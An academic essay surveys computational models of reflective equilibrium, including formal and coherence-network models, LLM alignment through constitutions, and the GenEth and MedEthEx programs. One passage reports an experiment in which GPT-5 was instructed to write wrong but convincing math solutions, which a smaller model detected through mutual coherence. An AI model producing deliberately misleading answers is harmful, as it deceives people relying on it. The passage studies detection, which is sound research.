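Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their formal model represents narrow reflective equilibrium, but describe two ways to include background theories. One is to include arguments that are valid only given a background theory. The medical reading of their example already has such an argument, in which accepting every refusal by a competent patient implies accepting a frightened patient's refusal of life-saving surgery. This follows only if a patient can be that frightened and still be competent. On a theory of competence that denies this, the doctor could consistently accept every competent refusal and still challenge the frightened patient's.

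The theory therefore strongly affects which principles the doctor can hold. But she can't revise it, because the arguments stay the same throughout the process. If she were very confident of both her principle and her verdict on the frightened patient, she might reasonably conclude that her theory of competence was wrong, but in the model she has to give up the principle or the verdict.

The other way is to add the background theory explicitly, as a fixed set of sentences that the doctor's commitments and principles should not contradict. In the example where she begins with five specific views, a random choice determines whether she ends up accepting every refusal or always doing what is best for the patient's health. A fixed theory that implied she should challenge the frightened patient would rule out accepting every refusal, so the outcome would no longer depend on a random choice.

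Whether this is an improvement depends on why she believes the theory. Her judgment about challenging the frightened patient was one of her five initial views. If the theory rests on that view alone, the model uses the same judgment twice, once as a commitment and once as a constraint that nothing may contradict. The model doesn't record what a fixed theory rests on, so the modeller would have to check separately whether the theory has independent support.

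Beisbart and colleagues observe that people typically hold background theories fixed while seeking reflective equilibrium. This is sensible for a single decision, since a doctor treating a patient shouldn't be revising psychology. But it falls short of Daniels's method, in which a well-supported moral judgment can sometimes count against a background theory.

### Networks in which a theory can lose

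In Paul Thagard's coherence networks, theories can be rejected like any other claim. Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt formulated coherence in 1998 as a constraint satisfaction problem. The network's elements are claims of any kind, including verdicts, principles, theories and facts. A positive constraint links two claims that support each other and is satisfied if both are accepted or both rejected. A negative constraint links two claims that conflict and is satisfied if exactly one is accepted. Each constraint has a weight, and the aim is to divide the claims into accepted and rejected to maximize the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

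A small example shows what this involves. Let the claims be:

- **P:** a doctor should accept every refusal by a competent patient.
- **J:** she should accept the religious patient's refusal.
- **K:** she should challenge the frightened patient's refusal.
- **T:** fear can stop competent patients from acting on their own values.

P and J support each other, as do T and K, while P and K conflict. All three constraints have a weight of 1.

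| Accepted | Rejected | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| P, J | K, T | 3 |
| K, T | P, J | 3 |
| J, K, T | P | 2 |

In the first row, the doctor rejects a psychological theory because it supports a verdict that conflicts with her principle. Theories can be revised here, perhaps too easily. The second row reverses every decision and scores the same. Reversing every decision would leave the score unchanged in any network of this kind, because the constraints depend only on whether two claims are both accepted or both rejected, or are split. Coherence can show which claims belong together, but something else must determine which group to believe, such as a decision to treat well-established findings as accepted from the start.

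The third row is arguably the most sensible, since the doctor keeps both verdicts and the theory and gives up only a principle that was too sweeping. It scores lowest because, under a positive constraint, rejecting P counts as a reason to reject J. But the religious patient's refusal may deserve respect even if not every refusal does. Beisbart and colleagues' model handles this better because the implication runs only from P to J, so the doctor can drop the principle without losing the verdict.

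Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker (2017), in *Computational models of ethical decision-making*, based a model of reflective equilibrium on coherence. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, describe the approach as using Thagard's theory to manage several principles in a context-sensitive way, with an artificial ethical adviser as one intended use. In a coherence network of this kind, a theory entered as a claim can be rejected. However, Beisbart and colleagues argue that neither Thagard nor Yilmaz and colleagues capture the core of reflective equilibrium, because they don't set a person's commitments against a separate theory.

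### Who is to blame for a wrong treatment

Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents*, use a coherence network to ask who is responsible when a doctor follows an AI system's diagnosis and the patient receives the wrong treatment. The possible answers include the developer, the doctor, the AI system and nobody. They then add claims that support or oppose these answers, drawing on facts about the case, moral theories, and analogies such as an accident involving an Uber self-driving car. The finished network has 30 claims, and every constraint has a weight of 1.

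Finding the most coherent division exactly is computationally hard, so the program approximates it. Each claim starts with an activation between −1 (strong disagreement) and 1 (strong agreement). In each round, each claim's activation decays by 5% and then rises or falls according to the activations of the claims linked to it. When the activations settle, the program accepts the claims with activations above zero.

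For claims that people can test, the starting value comes from evidence. If tests give a probability of 0.9 that the algorithm has a design error, the value is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. For ethical claims, it is the average of people's opinions. Ge and Zhu ran three scenarios:

| What they changed | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Design error in the algorithm starts at 0.8 | Developer and doctor |
| Malpractice starts at 0.6, and wrong judgment by the doctor at 0.2 | Doctor alone |
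| Two claims behind collective responsibility start at 0.8 | No individual |

The claims, constraints and weights are the same in all three, and the measure of coherence doesn't include the starting values. So the answers differ because the search began in different places, not because a different set of claims had become the most coherent. Ge and Zhu regard this sensitivity as an advantage, since responsibility should depend on the circumstances. That is reasonable for the design error, where investigators learned something about the case. It is much less convincing for collective responsibility, where they imagine that the government or something else enforces the belief. This enforcement affects the starting value as much as strong evidence of a faulty algorithm does.

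An average of survey answers also doesn't show whether the independence constraint is met. If people favour collective responsibility because they already feel that nobody should take the blame for such accidents, their opinion of the theory gives the verdict no additional support.

The program can reject a moral theory, but it can't reword one or think of a new one. Ge and Zhu leave this to people, who should revisit the claims and run the process again when regulations, opinions or the technology change. Jonker and colleagues propose a design centred on people's involvement. A person and an AI system share a knowledge base of principles, judgments and background theories, and either can object when something seems wrong. In their example, the two prepare for a negotiation that the person wants to be fair, and they have to consider whether fairness means dividing things equally, by contribution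 or by need. Anything in the knowledge base can be revised if the person agrees. Jonker and colleagues don't expect to automate this fully, and they note that wide reflective equilibrium doesn't claim to offer a nearly algorithmic procedure for moral decisions.

### Theories in a language model's training text

Someone has to choose the claims in the coherence networks and link them. Language models might do some of this work, and *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) tests them on building such networks. The models' training text also includes arguments for and against most well-known moral theories, and a lot of psychology, law and economics. Neuman thinks language models could support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, producing counterexamples and identifying inconsistent judgments.

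This would remove one obstacle, since no person can consider every relevant theory. But a model can accurately describe Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments without either affecting its own verdicts. The theories need to affect which principles the model arrives at.

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy matches the parts of the wide method with the training of language models as follows:

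| Wide reflective equilibrium | Training of a language model |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | Raw training text and unprompted feedback from users |
| Considered judgments | People's rankings of answers, selected examples of good answers, first drafts of constitutional principles |
| Principles | The constitution, the objectives in reward models, the trained model's own tendencies |
| Background theories | Ethical theories, law and psychology, but also constitutions, system prompts and reward models |
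| Equilibrium | A stable and defensible set of principles for the model's behaviour |

A reward model is a program that scores answers during training, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions. The constitution appears in three rows. This may be acceptable, because a person can also hold one belief both as a considered judgment and as a principle. But the constitution can't provide independent support for itself. If developers adopt a principle and then support it by citing the constitution that contains it, they have only one reason, like the determinist. Human rights law or research on bias could provide independent support as a background theory, if the developers would change the constitution when it conflicted with that law or research.

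Brophy acknowledges that a constitution is a set of instructions from the designers, whereas background theories should have support from other fields. He also says that Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, relies on a fixed document. The parallel fails here because neither a troubling case nor a better theory can change the principles during training.

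Brophy points out that a model may still reinterpret its principles, much as the US Supreme Court reinterprets the Constitution without amending it. This helps when a principle is vague, but it doesn't help much when a principle is clear and wrong. Developers can write a new constitution for the next model, but then the developers are the ones seeking equilibrium, as Brophy accepts when he says that designers perform the genuine reflective critique.

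He suggests that they could do it better by drafting principles with help from experts and the public, testing them on specific scenarios, examining them in light of ethical theories and research on cognitive bias, and revising whatever conflicted. A program would also score how well the model's judgments, the principles and the background theories cohere, and people would review the constitution if scores stayed low. Both the principles and the theories would then be open to revision. But a high score would be weak evidence that the principles are right if developers had trained the model to agree with them.

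Asscher and Musolesi (2026, *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*) use reflective equilibrium as an analogy for how models balance the ethics of a profession against ethics in general. A model giving legal advice might break a client's confidence only to prevent an imminent threat to someone, or also to prevent a vaguer one. Training can produce either balance by weighting goals differently. But they warn that this kind of optimisation is not fully reflective equilibrium. Optimisation looks for the best solution to an objective that is already specified, while reflective equilibrium involves revising the principles and judgments themselves.

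The warning applies partly to Beisbart and colleagues' model too. It revises principles and judgments, but always to increase a score whose formula and weights stay the same. A background theory could be a reason to change how the score is calculated. For example, a person who learned that simple moral theories are no more likely to be right than complicated ones might want to give simplicity less weight.

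Neuman fears that models will produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains", or retreat to safe abstractions that leave unclear whose interests must give way. He calls this danger "alignment-induced consensus" because training rewards models for acknowledging every perspective and recommending compromise. He proposes comparing models before and after this training to see how much moral variation it removes. He would also test them with invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, so that they can't rely on familiar political scripts.

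The choice between a welfare of 10 for everyone and a split of 4 and 20 would be a good test of this. A model might output the principle that a just society should promote overall welfare while protecting its most vulnerable members. Rawls and Harsanyi could both accept this principle and still choose different arrangements.

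## Telling whether an equilibrium has been reached

Someone who adjusts her principles and judgments to each other needs a way to tell when to stop. The Andersons' programs stop when the rule is complete and consistent. This test is easy to apply, but a program can pass it very early. MedEthEx's rule passed after two patients, and the next patient's case showed that the rule was wrong. Passing the test therefore means only that the rule fits the cases the program has been given so far.

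In Beisbart and colleagues' formal model, the agent stops at a fixed point, a combination of theory and commitments that she can't improve by changing either one alone. A stricter test would require a global optimum, the combination with the highest score. Beisbart and colleagues call a global optimum a *full* equilibrium if the theory and commitments are consistent and the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

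### Why the model always stops, sometimes too soon

Beisbart and colleagues prove that their agent always reaches a fixed point. It changes its theory or commitments only if this raises its score, so it can never return to a combination it has left. A finite list of sentences allows only finitely many combinations, so the agent eventually runs out of improvements. A real person isn't guaranteed to reach a fixed point, because they can keep thinking of new principles and meeting new cases.

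The agent may still miss the best combination of principles and commitments, because she changes only one of the two at a time. The doctor who began with contradictory commitments settled on the principle of accepting every refusal by a competent patient, and her score of 0.998 is the global optimum. If she had instead arrived at the opposite principle, always doing what is best for health, with commitments that matched it exactly, she would score only 0.992 but be stuck there. Changing only her principle would lower her score because the new one would contradict most of her commitments, and changing only her commitments would lower it because they would no longer fit her principle. She could reach the better combination only by changing both at once. The model doesn't lead her to this worse combination from her initial commitments, but it does leave some agents stuck in similar ones.

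An agent can get stuck at a fixed point that is not a global optimum because agreement between theory and commitments raises the score. Beisbart and colleagues show that if this agreement, which they call account, has no weight, every fixed point is a global optimum. But then the agent keeps all her initial commitments and adopts whichever theory is most systematic, even if it contradicts them. She has the best possible score but is in nothing like an equilibrium, which is why the extra conditions on consistency and fit are necessary.

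### How often the model finds the best state

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations of their seven-sentence example with random initial commitments. The fixed point was a global optimum in 95% of runs, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria, or about 71% of all runs. They ran another 500 with the initial commitments from their four worked examples and random weights. In these, 88% of the fixed points were global optima, and 65% of those were full equilibria, or about 57% of all runs.

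These are good results, but they come from a single small set of logical connections between sentences. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model on many randomly generated sets of connections and a wide range of weights. They also tried three variants. One makes penalties grow in proportion to the number of misfits instead of with its square. Another lets the agent change only one sentence at a time, and the last combines both changes. Their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* gives these results:

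| Version of the model | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that the process reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% |
| Proportional penalties | 73% | 33% |
| One sentence at a time | 33% | 27% |
| Proportional penalties, one sentence at a time | 45% | 14% |

The original model still usually finds a global optimum, though less often than in the first simulations. It also misses about half of the global optima, so an agent who reaches one may not know that an equally good alternative exists. The versions that change one sentence at a time, which are probably closer to how people think, do much worse and become less reliable as the number of sentences rises from six to nine.

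According to the *Summary* chapter, the share of full equilibria is rather low overall, although the model is fairly good at removing inconsistencies and avoiding new ones. All these results depend heavily on the weights. With some weights, an agent who changes one sentence at a time does as well as one who considers every possible change.

To check whether a fixed point is the best state, someone has to compare it with all the others. This is feasible with seven sentences but soon becomes impossible. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article "The Trolley Problem" that takes 25 sentences. An agent who considered every set of commitments would have to compare about 850 billion at each step. On most real topics, then, an agent can establish only that she has stopped finding improvements, not that she has reached a global optimum.

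### Two rules that fit every case

Even a perfect fit to the cases can leave open which principle is right. Under MedEthEx's rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. Another rule for the same patients grades the harm and the lost benefit from 0 to 2 each and adds the two grades. Under this rule, the doctor should accept every fully autonomous refusal and challenge any other refusal if the total is at least 2.

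The patient who believed the false rumour scores 0 + 1, so the doctor accepts his refusal. The man who denies his cancer scores 1 + 1 and the man with the facial growth scores 0 + 2, so she tries again with both. The refusal on religious grounds is fully autonomous, so she accepts it. The additive rule also gives the right verdict on the fifth training case, which appears only in the Andersons' conference paper.

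The two rules agree on 17 of the 18 possible combinations. They differ only when the refusal is not fully autonomous, some harm is at stake, and the patient would lose no further benefit. For example, a patient might refuse a dressing because of a false rumour and risk a minor infection. The total is 1, so the additive rule requires accepting his refusal, while MedEthEx's rule requires trying again.

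The additive rule treats harm and lost benefit as equally important, so the support that Anderson and colleagues claimed for Ross's ranking of harm above benefit depends on the verdict about this one combination. Anderson and Anderson report that MedEthEx's rule gets this combination right. If their ethicists judged it before seeing the rule, the verdict is weak evidence for Ross's ranking. Otherwise, the priority of harm may only reflect the order in which the program searches for rules.

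Which rule is simpler depends on the form in which the rules are written, so choosing the simpler one doesn't settle the matter either. The additive rule takes one line of arithmetic, but MedEthEx's clauses can't express addition, so it would need six of them, while the induced rule needs four. A program that could add might well have found the additive rule first, and the Andersons would then have had no reason to mention Ross.

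A more useful stopping test would have the program look for other rules that fit all the verdicts, find cases where the rules give different verdicts, and ask the ethicist about those cases. Choosing between these two rules would take only one question.

### Agents who each reach equilibrium and still disagree

If the same verdicts can support different principles, two people might each reach equilibrium without agreeing. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath trace such disagreement to different starting points. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used simulations to show that people who start from the same point can also end up disagreeing.

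As in the classifier-like model, a principle consists of a central case and a tolerance for cases that differ from it. Here each case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features, and an agent considers the cases one at a time. Some come with an intuition that she should accept or reject them. If an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can move the central case, change the tolerance, drop the intuition or postpone the decision. She never takes back a verdict, and the rules of the simulation guarantee that she reaches equilibrium.

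Suppose two agents both have the central case YYYN and tolerate one difference from it. They come across NYYY and feel that they should accept it, but it differs from the central case in two places. One agent moves her central case to NYYN and the other moves hers to YYYY. Each has made the smallest change that lets her accept the new case, but their principles now differ on six of the sixteen possible cases. Their next verdicts may differ too, and because neither agent can take a verdict back, the disagreement is likely to last.

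Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents who worked independently. When the agents began with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Beginning with the same principle helped, but agents diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. Groups converged well only when the agents also resolved conflicts in the same way, ranked the features in the same way, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried making the intuitions more systematic, so that all the cases an agent was inclined to accept shared some feature. This helped only when no more than about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions.

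The simulations probably exaggerate how much real people would disagree. The agents never talk, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would make them converge much faster. Real people can also take back their verdicts, so two people who compared their principles could reconsider the cases that divided them. But the cause of the divergence seems realistic. Two ethicists could enter the same contradictory pair of cases into GenEth, and one might add a feature while the other withdrew a verdict. Each would then have a rule that fitted all her verdicts, but the two rules could differ on many later cases.

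Kelly and McGrath consider whether a good method should lead people who follow it perfectly to agree in the end. That may be too much to ask, since there could be several reasonable ways to balance the same considerations. Still, someone who has reached equilibrium can't assume that other careful people would have reached the same principle.

### Coherent but wrong

If ten people hold ten conflicting principles in equilibrium, and there is a right answer, at most one of them has found it. This leads to an old objection to reflective equilibrium, that judgments can fit together perfectly and still be false. The doctor whose principle is that rich patients' wishes count for more would pass every stopping test. Critics conclude that adjusting judgments to fit each other can't make them credible if they weren't already.

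One reply is that equilibrium provides justification, which is different from truth. Norman Daniels's earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a person is justified in believing a principle if it coheres with her other beliefs after due reflection and revision. A defender of this view can say that the doctor is mistaken and also not yet justified, since she has hardly begun to consider the alternatives. This reply weakens the objection, but it gives no reason to expect further reflection to bring her closer to the truth.

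Some defenders therefore argue that considered judgments have a little credibility of their own from the start. Beisbart and colleagues attribute this view to the philosopher Catherine Elgin and mention it as one reason for their standard of faithfulness. If initial commitments are somewhat credible, staying close to them helps justify the result. Their other reason is that someone who moves too far from where she started has changed the subject. Only the first reason answers the objection, because a person can stick to the subject and still be wrong about it.

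Judgments probably differ in whether they have this initial credibility. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, verdicts on pushing someone in front of the boxcar were much more stable than verdicts on diverting it, so the verdicts on pushing seem a safer place to start. But stability is weak evidence of truth, because prejudices can be very stable too.

Defenders also reply that the critics offer no better method. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes advocates who call reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method". Anyone who tries to show that the doctor is wrong will presumably rely on other moral judgments, such as that wealth is irrelevant to medical care, and on how well those judgments fit together. This is a good answer to someone who hopes to do ethics without moral judgments. It doesn't show that the method is reliable, since the best available method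 could still be a poor one.

### Coherence and accuracy in language models

In fields where people know the right answers, we can test whether coherent answers tend to be correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models, mathematically and by experiment, in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They believe their results give reflective equilibrium firmer support by linking it to accuracy.

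They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, aₙ as the logarithm of its joint probability according to a model:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each term measures how predictable an answer is given the earlier ones. The total is never above 0, and a total closer to 0 means more coherent answers.

In their toy example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest divide equally among four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, with 17.5% choosing each. For either food, mayonnaise is less popular than each alternative, at 30% compared with 35%, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

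To find coherent answers to many questions, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique. The program starts with an answer to every question, then repeatedly picks a question at random and generates a new answer to it, given its current answers to all the others. Because the new answer is partly random, the program can escape from a mediocre combination that would trap the agent in Beisbart and colleagues' model. With suitable settings it eventually spends most of its time on highly coherent combinations, but it is not guaranteed to find them quickly. It also has no fixed point at which to stop, so someone has to decide when to end the search.

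Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence limits how misleading a spot check can be. Suppose someone knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, a set of answers will have an accuracy on those N questions that differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most:

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 32 percentage points if χ is −100, and about 15 if χ is −20. A spot check is a better guide to overall accuracy when the answers are more coherent. Coherent answers can still be inaccurate, and if they do badly on the spot check, most of the other answers are probably wrong too.

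Coherence also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, which Qiu and colleagues call the prior. They consider a program that balances accuracy on the known questions against coherence, and prove that a lower limit on its accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that the correct answers come from. They argue that the best available prior is a pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict text. They note that the theorem is about a guaranteed minimum, so other methods might do better in practice. They have not compared their method with others.

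The argument assumes that the prior already favours the truth to some extent. The model can get individual questions wrong, but the complete set of correct answers must be more coherent under the prior than an average set drawn from it. Otherwise the argument guarantees nothing, and the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

The assumption seems to hold for school mathematics. Qiu and colleagues had a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answer 100 word problems and then regenerate its answers over 40 rounds, using some of its other answers as examples. It never saw the correct answers. On 200 problems not used in this process, its accuracy rose from roughly 30% to between 38% and 40%.

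In another experiment, an even smaller model assessed GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Some were honest attempts, and for others Qiu and colleagues had told GPT-5 to be wrong but convincing. The small model gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it assessed each solution separately. It favored the honest ones when it assessed solutions to related problems together, because they did more to make each other probable. Mutual support was therefore a better sign of honesty than individual plausibility, at least for deception that GPT-5 produced on request.

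Coherence can also pull answers in a direction unrelated to truth. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job, and ran 2,048 rounds of the same kind of search. The answers became more alike as the scientific ones gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, although that style began in the minority and was no better suited to explaining photosynthesis. The model ended up describing photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues chose this set of questions because it showed the effect most clearly, and they measured style, not accuracy.

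The success in mathematics may not carry over to ethics. The correct answer to a word problem doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but the labels in a moral training set are people's verdicts, so a spot check against them would not reveal a prejudice those people share.

It is also hard to tell whether a prior favours the moral truth. Qiu and colleagues answer the worry about coherent falsehoods by pointing out that pretrained models already contain much knowledge. They add that mistaken ideologies almost always come to conflict with something new, as the moral defence of slavery conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But people could resolve that conflict by giving up either idea, and some defenders of slavery rejected universal rights. If a language model had learned only from the writings of a society in which nearly everyone accepted slavery, defending slavery would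 probably have been the more coherent answer, and most people in that society would have marked it correct. They would already have had to know that slavery was wrong to discover that the model was a bad prior.

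## Whose acceptance makes it an equilibrium

Suppose a program finds a rule that fits all of a doctor's verdicts, but the doctor reads it and doesn't believe it. On the standard account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, she is not in reflective equilibrium, because even an elegant theory does not count until she accepts it.

In their handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium*, Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) define the state as one in which a person's moral beliefs, principles and background theories cohere and she knows that they do. If the Andersons are right that MedEthEx's rule was implicit in the ethicists' verdicts, the ethicists' views already partly cohered, but they did not know this until somebody showed them the rule.

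### Describing a moral sense and deciding what to believe

In *Rawls on Justification*, Scanlon (2003) distinguishes two readings of the method. On the descriptive reading, it characterises the conception of justice that some person or group holds. On the deliberative reading, a person uses it to work out what to believe about justice. Eggleston notes that Scanlon regards the deliberative reading as primary.

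Rawls's writings support both. He compares a theory of justice to a linguist's account of grammar, which tries to state principles that sort sentences as a native speaker would. In his 1970s work he describes the moral theorist as a kind of observer who sets out the structure of other people's moral conceptions. He adds that someone who studies her own conception must keep her role as a theorist separate from her role as a person who holds it.

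The two readings give different reasons for the same steps. Both exclude verdicts that a person reaches when she is frightened or stands to gain. The descriptive reading excludes them because fear and self-interest hide the moral sense that the theorist wants to describe, and the deliberative reading because fear and self-interest make the verdicts less likely to be correct. The difference matters more once someone has found a principle. A linguist who discovers that speakers of a dialect use double negatives finishes her work by writing down a rule that allows them, but a doctor who discovers that she defers to rich patients still has to decide whether to continue.

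Scanlon thinks that on the descriptive reading the method doesn't seem to be a method of justification, especially when someone applies it to other people's judgments. It accurately describes various moral outlooks, but people would need some other method to choose between them.

Induction fits the descriptive reading far better. MedEthEx's rule could describe the ethicists' outlook perfectly even if the ethicists were badly wrong. *Against Reflective Equilibrium*, a set of online lecture notes, argues that a method that only identifies the principles implicit in people's fast, intuitive responses belongs to moral psychology and is not a way of doing ethics. The notes use this as part of an argument against reflective equilibrium in general. That seems too quick, because a person who uses reflective equilibrium can reject the principles she finds in herself, which MedEthEx can't do.

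A description can still help someone deliberate. The doctor can't decide whether to keep deferring to rich patients until she knows that she does it, and she might first learn this from a program. But her deliberation begins when she reads the rule, after the program has finished.

### What the agreement test measures

GenEth could serve as a tool for an ethicist because it links each clause of its principle to the cases behind it. If she dislikes a clause, she can see which verdicts produced it, then reject it or sincerely accept it. If she accepts it, it doesn't matter that a program found it, just as it wouldn't matter if she had found it in a book.

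Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test" to evaluate GenEth's principles. It compares the action a system prefers in a dilemma with the action an ethicist prefers. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, responding to refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched the system's. Most of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17 of the 28.

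The figure makes the system look somewhat better than it is. About 60% of the questions were training cases, which GenEth had built its principles to fit. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four matched the system on 95 of their 112 answers, or about 85%. That is still fairly high, and is some evidence that the verdicts were not peculiar to one person.

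The ethicists were asked only what to do, so their answers are not evidence that they endorsed the principles. Six of the eight driving questions were training cases. An ethicist could agree with all eight answers and then reject the driving principle after reading it. She might notice that if the car can avoid a collision only by leaving its lane, the principle ranks each option above the other. Another ethicist who disagreed with the system about a case might read the principle, find it convincing and change her mind about the case. The test would count her original answer as a failure, although this is the kind of change Rawls hoped a good principle could bring about.

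Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the score by rewording the questions to make the ethically relevant features clearer. Some of the 17 disagreements may well have been misunderstandings, but others may have been real conflicts between a principle and a considered judgment, and someone seeking reflective equilibrium would want to know which. Anderson and Anderson could have tested endorsement by showing the four outside ethicists the principles and asking what they would now do about their disagreements, which would have required only a few more questions.

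Many users of such a tool would not be ethicists. A doctor might follow MedEthEx's advice because she trusts the experts behind it, which could be sensible on a busy ward. But she would still lack moral understanding, which Kauppinen and Hirvelä consider the main benefit of reflective equilibrium. Someone who understands why an action is right can explain it to others and can tell how the answer would change in a different situation. MedEthEx's clauses would help the doctor with the second of these, since they specify how the recommendation changes when a refusal is less than fully autonomous. They wouldn't help her explain why autonomy should matter so much, and the principle wouldn't really be hers until she found a reason she believed.

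### A portrait without a sitter's consent

If the program is meant to model someone's moral outlook, that person doesn't have to endorse its principles, and the agreement test is roughly the right one. GenEth's results look like a model of one person's outlook, because they match the project's own ethicist perfectly and the other ethicists less well. The five ethicists disagreed with each other on 11 questions, so a single set of principles can't describe all their views accurately.

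A model of someone *seeking* reflective equilibrium would have to include her accepting or rejecting what she finds. In Beisbart and colleagues' formal model, the agent automatically adopts whichever change raises her score most, so the model assumes her acceptance rather than explaining it.

The claim that the program itself is the reasoner does worst here, because GenEth has no attitude toward its principle. Suppose someone reversed all four verdicts from which MedEthEx learned. The program would just as readily produce a new rule, equally complete and consistent, under which a doctor should keep pressing the devout patient and leave alone the man who denies his cancer. A person who had endorsed the original principle would protest, or at least ask what had happened, but nothing in the program distinguishes a principle it has accepted from one it has merely output.

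### Judgments from the public

The program works from ethicists' verdicts rather than its own, and some philosophers also want to work from other people's judgments. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, proposes that the public should supply the case judgments while a philosopher supplies the principles and makes the revisions. Philosophers tend to see at once which principle a case is meant to support, and they may have defended or attacked that principle for years. Baderin compares the public to independent coders, who classify scientists' observations without knowing what the experiment is meant to show.

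Baderin doesn't want the public to supply principles as well. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit tried something close to this in a study of disadvantage, interviewing disadvantaged people and those who work with them. Baderin objects that most people have no worked-out moral principles, and that the principles they do hold often conflict with their verdicts. In research by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols, people rejected the general principle that anyone can deserve extra rewards for lucky talents, but tended to say that particular talented people deserved more.

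When the public is divided about a case, Baderin would start from the majority's verdict but give it less weight if it conflicts with a plausible principle. The philosopher can overrule the public, though Baderin thinks a philosopher who does so consistently isn't serious about the method.

The Stanford Encyclopedia questions how, on this proposal, principles and judgments can adjust to each other when the judgments are the public's. A philosopher can set aside a public verdict, but the people who gave it still hold it. Perhaps the best answer is that public verdicts work by influencing her own. If she learns that nearly everyone disagrees with her about a case, she may come to doubt her verdict and adopt theirs, which she can then keep or withdraw as her own. This fits Eggleston's view that the intuitions that matter in reflective equilibrium are those of the person deliberating, but it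 means that the equilibrium is still the philosopher's and the public only advises her.

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), the bioethicist Julian Savulescu suggests making policy by identifying public values through surveys, interviews, citizens' juries or machine learning, and then bringing them into line with a wide range of moral theories. In one of his surveys, participants could save one person, save five, or toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Only 2 of 109 chose the coin. Savulescu points out that utilitarians would also save the five, and so would people behind a veil of ignorance, since each would have five chances in six of being in the larger group. He concludes that saving the greater number is a highly plausible policy.

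He and Dominic Wilkinson built this into an algorithm for allocating ventilators when there are too few. Its compulsory first step compares patients by how much ventilation would raise their chance of survival and how long they would need it. Ten ventilators save about eight people if each patient has an 80% chance of surviving with one and no chance without, but about two if the chance with one is 20%. If patients need two weeks of ventilation instead of six, the same ventilators can treat three times as many people. Later steps, such as holding a lottery among the remaining patients or giving some weight to age, are optional and depend on which other values a society wants to include.

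This procedure is clear, and people who disagree with a step can see where to change it. But Savulescu acknowledges that he and Wilkinson did not try to make the theories and the public values cohere. They found a point on which two theories and most of the public already agreed, without revising the theories or the judgments to fit each other.

People in the surveys also preferred to save patients without disabilities, a preference that would have tested the method harder. Savulescu thinks there is a strong argument for giving people who are blind, deaf or paralysed equal consideration, because they have intact mental lives and report being as happy as others once they have adapted. If he is right, the public's judgment ought to change. He could leave that judgment out of the algorithm, but the equilibrium would be collective only if the public heard the argument and was persuaded.

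The table shows how these approaches divide up the work.

| | Case judgments come from | Principles come from | Who can reject the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | The reasoner | The reasoner, who may borrow them | The reasoner |
| Baderin | The public | A philosopher | The philosopher |
| Ventilator algorithm | Surveys of the public | Existing moral theories | The designers, and whoever adopts it |
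| GenEth | Ethicists | The program | The ethicist using it |

### Who is justified by the result

Scanlon also distinguishes between a principle being justified and a person being justified in accepting it. A principle is justified if good and sufficient reasons support it. A person is justified in accepting a principle if she accepts it for reasons that she reasonably takes to be good and sufficient. She can be justified even if the principle isn't, because there may be an objection that nobody could have expected her to know about.

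An ethicist who has examined GenEth's principle and found no reason to revise it or her verdicts may be justified in accepting it. It doesn't follow that the principle is justified, or that anyone else would be justified in accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Scanlon's view that even someone who has sought reflective equilibrium carefully and is well informed need not be justified in accepting the principles she reaches. Other people should find out where her reasoning diverged from theirs and ask who made the better decision at that point. GenEth makes this easier than most philosophers do, because it keeps the cases and shows which clauses they support.

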